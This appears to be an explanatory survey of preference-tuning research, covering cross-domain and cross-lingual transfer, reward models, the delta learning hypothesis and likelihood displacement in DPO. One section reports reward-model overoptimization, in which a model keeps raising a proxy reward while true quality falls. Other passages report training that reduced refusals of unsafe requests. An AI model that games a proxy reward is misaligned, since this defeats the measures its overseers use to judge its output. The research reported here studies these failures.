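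For a personal style, by contrast, demonstrations are cheaper than labels. If 500 labels can't match four demonstrations, each demonstration is worth more than 125 labels. At a dollar per label, labels would be cheaper only if each email took more than $125 worth of the user's time to write, and few emails take that long.

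## Experiments that train on one task's preferences and test on another

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preference labels from votes on Reddit's AskEngineers forum and tested them on cooking questions from AskCulinary. They repeated the experiment with two other pairs of domains. In one, they trained models on labels comparing summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summarising news articles. In the other, the labels showed which of two responses to a request about cybercrime was safer, and the test requests concerned violence and physical harm.

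Each run started from a pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B, that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Some runs stopped after SFT, and others continued with DPO, KTO, ORPO or a reinforcement learning method (PPO or GRPO). The language model GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one from the dataset, and each piece of advice with the dataset answer that forum readers had preferred. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model won.

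### From Reddit posts to news articles

GRPO, which Gunjal and colleagues used with their rubrics, is a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO trains an extra network to estimate what score a response ought to get, so that it can reward responses that do better than expected. GRPO has the model write several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. A response with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ gets the advantage

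$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four summaries of one post score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the last summary more likely and the first less likely, with a limit on the size of each update and the usual KL penalty. Subtracting the average removes any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so GRPO uses only the differences that preference labels can determine. Dividing by the spread has a less welcome effect. Scores of 1.9, 2, 2 and 2.1 produce almost the same advantages as before, so training pushes just as hard when the reward model can barely tell the summaries apart.

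These are the win rates for Llama when all the training data came from Reddit. The gap is the Reddit win rate minus the news win rate.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |

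Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. They suggest that DPO keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes the chosen responses in one fixed dataset, while GRPO trains on new responses that change as the model changes.

For a developer who only wants news summaries, the news column is the relevant one. All three methods did about equally well there, raising the win rate by 22 to 24 points over SFT, so the Reddit labels helped a good deal with news, as they did in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. GRPO has a small gap mainly because it improved the Reddit summaries by only 3 points over SFT, and PPO has a negative gap because it made them worse. DPO has a large gap only because the labels helped even more with Reddit than with news.

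Reddit preference labels also helped with news summarization about as much as news demonstrations did. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, with no preference training, had a 57.31% win rate on news. DPO on Reddit labels matched that without any news summaries. This comparison somewhat overstates how useful the labels are, because the news summaries in this dataset are poor demonstrations.

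When demonstrations of the target task do exist, the order of training matters. SFT on news summaries followed by DPO on Reddit labels gave 56.82% on news, and adding SFT on Reddit summaries between the two steps raised this to 65.56%. This result supports the usual advice to fine-tune on text like the labelled responses before DPO.

OLMo's results differed enough to discourage exact predictions. Before any fine-tuning, its win rate was almost as high on news (39.14%) as on Reddit (41.78%). After SFT on both kinds of summary and DPO on the Reddit labels, its win rate was 87.78% on Reddit and 66.90% on news.

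### From engineers to cooks

Borrowing preferences seems to have worked in the advice experiment, where the gap between engineering and cooking questions stayed near zero in most runs. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that what makes an answer helpful carries over more easily than writing style does.

The pretrained Llama model won 61.37% of its comparisons on cooking questions, and 61.45% after SFT and DPO on the engineering data. Training on the engineers' votes had no measurable effect on the cooking answers. A small gap is consistent with either no effect or successful transfer.

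One user asked why recipes put chopped celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey, and whether string beans would work instead. The model trained on engineering labels answered that the vegetables keep the bird from sticking and soak up fat that might smoke or catch fire. A model whose SFT data also included cooking answers replied that the vegetables flavour the drippings, which make good stock and gravy. The first answer focuses on managing heat and fat rather than on flavour, but GPT-5-nano often rated the two styles as similarly helpful.

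To see how much this mattered, Karouzos and colleagues gave the judge new instructions that asked for a professional culinary manner and ordinary kitchen terms and discouraged engineering jargon. The win rate of the DPO model trained on engineering data fell from 61.45% to 57.62%. They infer that the gaps were near zero partly because the judge didn't detect the wrong style.

That is probably true, but the new judge has its own biases. A model fine-tuned on answers from the cooking forum lost 3.5 points under the same instructions, almost as much as the engineers' model. People on a cooking forum don't all write like professional chefs, so the judge may have rewarded polish as well as suitability for the kitchen.

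The original judge matched human opinion about as well as people did. It agreed with individual annotators on 62% to 80% of the advice comparisons, and annotators agreed with one another on 69% to 77%. However, the annotators needed no expertise in either subject, so neither they nor the judge can be relied on to catch a well-written answer that contains a factual error, such as the wrong way to preserve green beans.

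### From cybercrime to violence

The safety results were worse. A response counted as safe if OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag it. The pretrained Llama model's responses were safe 38.4% of the time on cybercrime and 32.9% on violence. With GRPO and a reward model trained on the cybercrime labels, these rates rose to 43.9% and 39.5%.

The change of subject doesn't fully explain the result, because the labels hardly taught the model to refuse requests about cybercrime either. A preference label only shows which response in a pair is better, so both may have been dangerous.

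KTO did better than DPO in one case, when applied to OLMo without earlier SFT. It reached 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, compared with 55.2% and 58.1% for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues think KTO's separate labels for good and bad responses may be the reason, although they made those labels from the same pairs DPO used.

### Answers from a stronger model

Karouzos and colleagues also made preference data for the target domains without collecting any judgements. A much larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, generated three responses to each target prompt. Each became the chosen response in a pseudo-labelled pair, and the dataset's own response became the rejected one. For news, the rejected response was the human-written summary.

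This rule assumes that the teacher always writes better than the people whose responses are in the dataset. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano judged the teacher's response better in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. GPT-5-nano then also scored the trained models against the same kind of human-written response, so a model that learned to copy the teacher was almost certain to do well.

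Llama's win rate on news rose to 78.50% with DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs and to 83.37% with SFT on the teacher's responses alone. Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher write summaries of Reddit posts and trained on those, to find out whether the improvement came from the teacher or from the news articles.

| Training data | SFT: Reddit | SFT: news | DPO: Reddit | DPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
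| Original Reddit data | 59.57% | 36.07% | 89.87% | 58.09% |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.41% | 44.15% | 90.52% | 62.88% |
| Teacher's summaries of news articles | 95.70% | 83.37% | 95.79% | 78.50% |

With DPO, training on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts raised the score on news by 4.8 points, and having the teacher summarize news articles instead added another 15.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from training in the target domain.

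The Reddit results make that conclusion doubtful. A model fine-tuned on the teacher's news summaries had a 95.70% win rate on Reddit posts, 23 points higher than the model fine-tuned on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts. If matching the domain were the main cause, the Reddit-trained model should have had the higher win rate on Reddit. The news set was larger, but training on a tenth of it still gave 92.75% on Reddit. The news summaries seem to have been better training data for summarisation in general, though the experiment doesn't show why, and the control probably overstates the effect of matching the domain.

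In the table, transfer from news to Reddit also appears much easier than transfer from Reddit to news. Each of the three experiments used human labels in only one direction, so it is unknown whether training on cooks' votes would have helped more with engineering questions than training on engineers' votes helped with cooking questions.

Pseudo-labelling worked about as well with a random tenth of the data as with the full set. With the smaller set, the win rate on news rose from 83.37% to 83.68% with SFT, from 83.01% to 84.38% with KTO, and from 82.38% to 82.58% with ORPO, but fell from 78.50% to 77.08% with DPO. The full set covered about 287,000 articles, so a tenth is still nearly 29,000, and these results don't show that a few hundred examples would be enough.

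SFT on the teacher's answers did better than DPO and no worse than the other methods that used the rejected responses. On the safety task, DPO did real damage to OLMo. SFT on the teacher's careful refusals brought the share of safe responses to violent requests up to 95.6%, and DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs then brought it down to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO on the same data stayed above 95%. (A model that refused every request would also pass the moderation filter, and the experiment didn't test for that.)

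So the useful part of these pseudo-labels was the chosen responses, which are demonstrations written by a model. A developer with a model that does the task well can get demonstrations from it and skip the pairs. If no model does the task well, this method would mark poor responses as chosen.

The teacher's answers also made the outputs more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning. Their measure was one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46 and DPO on Reddit data scored 0.24. After pseudo-labelling, SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25.

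Sixteen similar summaries of one article may not be a problem, since they all cover the same content. It is more worrying that summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football rules all followed the same pattern, starting with "The article discusses" and going on to what the author argues or recommends. About 10% of the trained model's summaries followed this pattern, close to the teacher's 10.5%, compared with 0.2% of those written by people. The judge compared only one pair of summaries at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition.

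### The same preference in another language

Reward models transfer more easily between languages than between subjects, at least when people want the same things in both languages. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained a reward model on judgements of text in one language and used it to improve a model's output in another. Both models started from a multilingual language model, so the reward model could already process the target language even though it had not been trained on any judgements of text in that language.

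The experiments covered summarization in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. In most cases, a reward model trained on preferences in one language improved output in another, whether it was used to pick the best of several samples (best-of-N) or to guide reinforcement learning. For some language pairs, human readers preferred the result to the starting model's output in over 70% of comparisons. Across all 30 ordered pairs of different summarization languages, best-of-N with the transferred reward model won 58.8% of comparisons against the starting model, as judged by a larger language model. Translating the labelled data into the target language and training a reward model on it won 57.5%, and this method requires a new reward model for each language.

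A reward model trained in a different language sometimes did better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models learn a bias toward particular words, and that a model generating Spanish, for example, has little chance to exploit the bias of a German reward model. Their evidence is slight, since word counts predicted the reward models' scores only a little better when the reward model and the text shared a language (an $R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63).

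These experiments mostly assumed that demonstrations existed in the target language. When Wu and colleagues used machine-translated demonstrations instead, best-of-N results dropped substantially, because best-of-N can only choose among the starting model's outputs. Reinforcement learning results dropped little, except in some runs that broke down. Much of the loss came from a mismatch in the kind of text rather than from translation errors. For instance, the German demonstrations did not come from the same mix of news and how-to articles as the English ones, and the loss was smaller when Wu and colleagues used only how-to articles.

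*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), a later paper, does not use a separate reward model. Its method starts with a model already trained on English preferences and uses that model's log-ratios, the implicit rewards in DPO, to label the model's own responses in other languages. It scores them against the English version of the instruction to avoid translating the responses. The paper reports improvements in English and the other languages, including some with less training text.

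The standard for a good summary is roughly the same across languages. Wu and colleagues expect preferences to transfer less well where standards depend on culture. By the same reasoning, they should transfer less well between groups with different standards, such as engineers and cooks.

### Many datasets, one recipe

If a developer has to borrow preference data from another task, the choice of dataset may matter more than anything done with it afterwards. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, and ran DPO on it separately with each of 14 preference datasets. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. This table gives the average score for six of the datasets.

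| Preference data | Who judged | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers comparing chatbots | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| SHP-2 | Reddit voters | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Forum voters | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People rating separate qualities | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| Helpful and Harmless | People choosing between responses | 158,530 | 58.1 |
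| UltraFeedback | A model rating separate qualities | 60,908 | 61.0 |

Training on SHP-2, half a million pairs of Reddit answers, added 0.1 points. Karouzos and colleagues took their engineering votes from a version of the same collection, so it is less surprising that their cooking answers did not improve. HelpSteer did about as well as a dataset 17 times its size. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to its labels, which come from separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness instead of one overall verdict.

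The average scores hide trade-offs that would matter to a developer borrowing a dataset. Training on StackExchange votes raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 67.4 but lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6, even though much of StackExchange is about programming. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers tended to prefer the more toxic response. Factual knowledge scores differed by no more than a point across datasets. A borrowed dataset can change how a model answers, but a developer shouldn't expect it to teach the model facts about cooking.

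Ivison and colleagues also used a reward model to score responses to prompts it wasn't trained on, aiming to improve results on school mathematics with general preference labels from UltraFeedback. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and unlabelled questions from the mathematics benchmark's training set raised accuracy from 46% to as much as 62%. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, using the mathematics questions gave worse results than using the UltraFeedback prompts from the reward model's training.

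For the cooking assistant, a collection of cooking questions could therefore be worth having even without answers, if the reward model is large enough to score responses to them accurately. With a small reward model, the engineering questions may work better. However, this result comes from mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. When Ivison and colleagues mixed mathematics and coding questions into the prompts to improve general performance, the overall score usually fell slightly.

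### Responses from the model or from elsewhere

Preference pairs borrowed from another task are almost always off-policy. Whether this is harmful depends on how much training has to shift the model's distribution of responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial preferences based on response length so that they could calculate the true quality of every response.

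In one task, shorter was always better, so the starting model seldom wrote the best responses. Training on fresh samples from the current model shortened responses sooner than training on older samples. In a second task, the best length was the average length in the data, about 203. The model already wrote responses of that length, and the age of the samples made little difference. In a third task, shorter was again better, but the researchers had truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data, so the data no longer resembled the model's own output. Fresh samples had their largest advantage in this task. A reward model trained on the original pairs supplied all the scores, so no person judged the fresh samples.

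The third task most closely resembles borrowing preference pairs from another task. Its results suggest that if the borrowed responses are unlike anything the language model writes, the developer should train a reward model on them and sample new responses from the language model, but that if the language model already writes roughly what is wanted, the pairs can be used as they are. Tajwar and colleagues saw the same benefit from fresh samples when they trained Pythia-1.4B on general instructions, using a reward model in place of human labellers.

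Later work suggests that the benefit of on-policy data depends on the task and the model. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that it helps mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the quality of off-policy responses could outweigh their mismatch with the model being trained. A Mistral model with little fine-tuning learned more from pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far stronger model, than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned, learned more from their own responses.

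The teacher's success in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments may not fully apply elsewhere, because they started from pretrained models, which have the most to gain from a stronger model's answers. A developer in 2026 would more likely start from an instruction-tuned model and might gain less from a teacher, or even get worse results with one, though the experiments didn't test this.

Developers can also combine the two sources. For those who can't have responses judged throughout training, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model writes one batch of responses before training and the developer mixes the resulting pairs with an existing dataset.

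### Pushing a reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues found that optimizing too far against a reward model makes summaries worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens. Human labels would have cost too much for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's outputs.

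At first both scores rose, and then the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$\alpha$ describes how fast the output improves at the start, and $\beta$ how quickly errors in the reward model erode that improvement. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

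With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at $d=2$, a divergence of 4. Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so it reaches this peak at about 150 samples per prompt. With 16 samples it has 90% of the possible gain, so a developer would lose little by keeping N small in this example. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because every update can move the model further from its starting point.

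More labels and larger reward models both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times did not. For a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

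They found no simple formula for how the curve changes with the number of labels, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes. The same problem occurs with DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score, and finds that correcting for length doesn't remove the decline and may make it worse.

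Gao and colleagues' smaller reward models were trained on labels from the same judge that later assessed them, on the same kind of prompt. A borrowed reward model has a further source of error because its labels come from a different task. The gold score would then probably peak lower and sooner, although these experiments did not measure this. A developer with no judgements from the target domain also has no gold score to watch, and would see only the borrowed reward model's score going up.

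Here too, a couple of hundred labels from cooks would be useful for comparing an early version of the assistant with a late one. Other abilities are worth testing at the same time. When Ivison and colleagues kept training against a reward model, scores on a chat benchmark continued to improve after scores for mathematics and following precise instructions had started to drop.

### Choosing a ready-made reward model

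Many developers will choose a reward model from a public ranking and download it instead of training their own. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides one such ranking, based on tests of more than 100 reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, in areas that include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

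Reward models with higher scores tended to do better in best-of-N sampling. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, likewise found that reward models with better scores picked better answers to coding and mathematics problems. This is expected, because choosing the best of four responses in a test is nearly the same task as choosing the best of sixteen in use.

For reinforcement learning, the ranking was much less reliable. Malik and colleagues found that results could fall considerably when the reward model and the language model came from different model families, even if the reward model ranked near the top. Ivison and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in 2024. Training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on more datasets raised its score on the original RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the language model trained with it fell from 62.2 to 61.6. In Wu and colleagues'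 experiments, ranking the source languages by the reward model's accuracy on target-language labels barely predicted which would produce the best summaries (a rank correlation of 0.1). Their Vietnamese reward model was hardly more accurate in Vietnamese than always giving the most common answer, yet it worked well when used for other languages.

One reason may be that a benchmark contains responses from many models, while in reinforcement learning the reward model scores thousands of responses from a single model that is being trained to get higher scores. A reward model can be accurate on the benchmark but misjudge certain kinds of responses from that model. The cooking developer could therefore use a public ranking to pick a reward model for best-of-N sampling, after checking it on some cooking answers. For reinforcement learning, it would be safer to shortlist reward models built on the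 same model family as the assistant, do a short training run with each, and have cooks compare the results.

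## Experiments with preference pairs made from weak models

A developer with no demonstrations, task labels or stronger model to copy from can still make preference pairs by having two weak models answer each prompt and using the better model's answer as the chosen response. SFT on the chosen answers would teach a stronger model to write like a weaker one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) claim that preference training on the pairs can still improve the stronger model, because the signal comes from the quality gap, or delta, between the two answers.

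The hypothesis is that for some natural preference pairs, SFT on the chosen response would harm the model or at best do nothing, while preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the quality of that response. This need not be true of every pair with a quality gap.

### Weak responses and stronger students

The first test used UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models and scores from GPT-4. Geng and colleagues removed every response by a model with a rating above 1100 on Chatbot Arena. The two models they trained, which they call students, had ratings of 1103 and 1176, so every remaining response came from a model that voters ranked below both students. This table gives the students' average scores on eight benchmarks.

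| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT hurt the 8B model most in following precise instructions, lowering its score from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO on the same data raised that score to 81.1. The responses were weak, but GPT-4 had ranked them, so this test still relied on a strong judge.

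A second test defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response, so it needed no judge. When asked to include bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 of them on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preferences lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs where both responses had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

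The pairs trained the model to produce more of whatever distinguished the chosen responses from the rejected ones, but they didn't indicate how much more. This supports the hypothesis, but it also means that if the chosen and rejected responses differ in some trivial habit, the model may learn to exaggerate it.

In a third test, DPO trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family on 50,000 prompts. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed pairs suggests that the gain came from the order of preference and not from the extra training.

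### How the Tülu 3 preference data were made

For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues took the preference data for Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced everything that had come from a strong model. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the developers made the original data.

The Tülu developers used some prompts from SFT and some new ones. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of large and small ones, and each model wrote a response. They also made pairs in which one response came from the Tülu model itself after SFT. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from those with lower means. If four responses averaged 4.75, 4.25, 4.0 and 3.0, the gap between the chosen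 and rejected responses could be 0.5, 0.75 or 1.75.

The set for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs. In 19,890 of them, the rejected response was designed to break one of the prompt's constraints. GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to relax that constraint, and a response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original. For example, if a prompt asked for a vegan cake that takes under an hour, GPT-4o might drop the word "vegan", and a recipe with eggs would become the rejected response. These pairs improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions, but similar sets for mathematics and coding did not improve the skills they targeted.

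The choice of judge made little difference. In a trial on 10,000 prompts, the average score was 57.3 with ratings from GPT-4o and 56.6 with ratings from Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest of five judges. Adding new prompts helped more than adding new pairings of the same responses, which brought no overall gain when they expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs.

### Model size as a labelling rule

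Geng and colleagues kept the original prompts and the student, the 8B Tülu model after SFT, but changed the responses and the labels. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. The labels depend only on model size, so nobody had to judge the responses. They estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for the original data cost about 10,000 dollars, and that generating responses with a 3B model took about 6% of the original computation. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks.

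| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

For the best pair, Geng and colleagues reported the result from the best of five random seeds, a practice they adopted from Tülu 3, so its 0.4-point lead is effectively a tie. A tie is still surprising, because GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the original data 4.44 out of 5 and those from Qwen 3B only 3.98.

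In one pair that the student model could learn from, the problem asks how many cupcakes are left after a pupil brings 30 to her class. The class has 27 pupils, including her, but three are ill that day, and she also gives one cupcake each to the teacher and the aide. Qwen 3B counted 26 people and answered 4. Qwen 1.5B left out the two adults and answered 6.

However, Qwen 3B is a weak teacher only on average. It scored 63.1 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with the student's 31.2. It also beat the student on six of the other ten benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the student's total gain. Skills in which the chosen model was worse than the student provide fairer evidence. Qwen 3B scored 64.0 at following precise instructions, and its responses raised the student's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2 on school mathematics, and its responses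 raised the student's score from 76.0 to 79.8. These gains were larger than usual. Across the four benchmarks on which Qwen 3B was worse than the student, its responses raised the student's score by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 6.2 across all eleven.

The size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. The student's average score was 63.4 with the size rule's labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. Most of the difference came from one chat benchmark that corrects for length, probably because GPT-4o favoured longer answers.

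The rule is less reliable on tasks where correctness matters most. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size-based labels with known answers. On reasoning questions, the larger model was correct in only about 66% of the pairs where exactly one response was right. On tasks that required searching for information, it was correct in 84.5% to 89.1% of such pairs. These pairs made up less than a quarter of the data, and in most of the others both responses were wrong. In one case, training a stronger student, Qwen3-8B, on pairs that ranked a 7B search model above the 3B version lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

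A larger model can also be worse at something the developer cares about. Qwen 3B resists jailbreaks less well than Qwen 1.5B (average scores of 57.6 and 71.1), so the size rule marked the less safe model's responses as preferred. After training on these pairs, the student's jailbreak-resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop.

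*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports another drawback of using the same pair of models to generate all the responses. Every model has stylistic tendencies, and a student can lower the DPO loss by learning which model's style to prefer. In the paper's experiments, DPO on responses from a single pair of models did consistently worse than DPO on responses from several pairs.

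Two other methods that use weak models need some preference data to begin with, whereas the size rule needs only prompts and two models of known rank. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model learns from existing preference labels and then labels new pairs for a stronger model. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* trains a strong model on the change that preference training made in a weak one.

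### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a method that sorts points into two classes. Each classifier is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the perfect classifier's arrow. Accuracy falls linearly from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°, so a student with 80% accuracy is 36° off, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° off.

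The student is trained to prefer the better teacher's answers to the weaker teacher's. Examples on which the teachers agree have no effect. The others move the student, on average, in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the weaker teacher's. Because the better teacher's vector has a larger component in the correct direction, the difference also has a component in that direction, however bad both teachers are. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which harm the student when they are in the same direction as its own errors.

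Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles of the student, the better teacher and the weaker one, and give every arrow a length of 1. Let $e_0$ be the part of the student's arrow at right angles to the perfect one, which is its error, and $e_\Delta$ the same part of the difference between the teachers. The main condition of the theorem is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,(e_0\cdot e_\Delta).$$

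The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is how much the teachers reinforce the student's existing error. In the example, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the right side shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In 2,000 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.013. Geng and colleagues calculate that, above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student.

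The theorem guarantees only a small improvement. If the errors of all three classifiers are unrelated, stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would turn the student's arrow towards the difference between the teachers' arrows, which has an accuracy of only about 57%, lower than either teacher's. The language models' much larger gains must depend on something the theorem leaves out.

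Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some errors. Suppose the student and the larger teacher both recommend boiling jars of green beans in an ordinary pot, while the smaller teacher recommends a pressure canner. The size rule then labels the dangerous answer as preferred, and training on the pair reinforces the student's existing mistake.

### How wide the gap should be

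To test how the size of the gap affects training, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on the five-point scale. The student improved more as the average gap widened to about 0.55, but wider gaps brought no further gain. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. When the chosen responses came from Qwen 1.5B, the student improved less than expected from the gap, probably because that model was so much weaker than the student.

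Training on two datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. All three models write much better than the student, and training made the student less likely to produce either response in a pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour.

An average gap also reveals little about individual pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap in ability between the two models from the gap in quality within each pair. An average of 0.55 could mean that every pair differs by 0.55, or that just over a quarter of the pairs differ by 2 points and the rest don't differ at all. In the second case, a model would learn only style from most of the pairs.

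### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduce the term "likelihood displacement" for a known weakness of DPO, in which the chosen response's probability falls during training. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely. A language model represents each possible next word by a list of numbers, and DPO pushes the model in the direction of the chosen word's numbers minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the negation,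 and what remains can point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts the effect. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the model's internal representations as it reads response $y$. The score is

$$H(y_c)\cdot H(y_r) - \lVert H(y_c)\rVert^2,$$

and it is higher when the model represents the chosen and the rejected response alike. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on small subsets. The subsets with the highest scores made the chosen responses much less likely, and those with the lowest scores made them more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

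Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The share of requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though refusals were labelled as better. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the model learned to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar hidden embeddings, adjusted for length, prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

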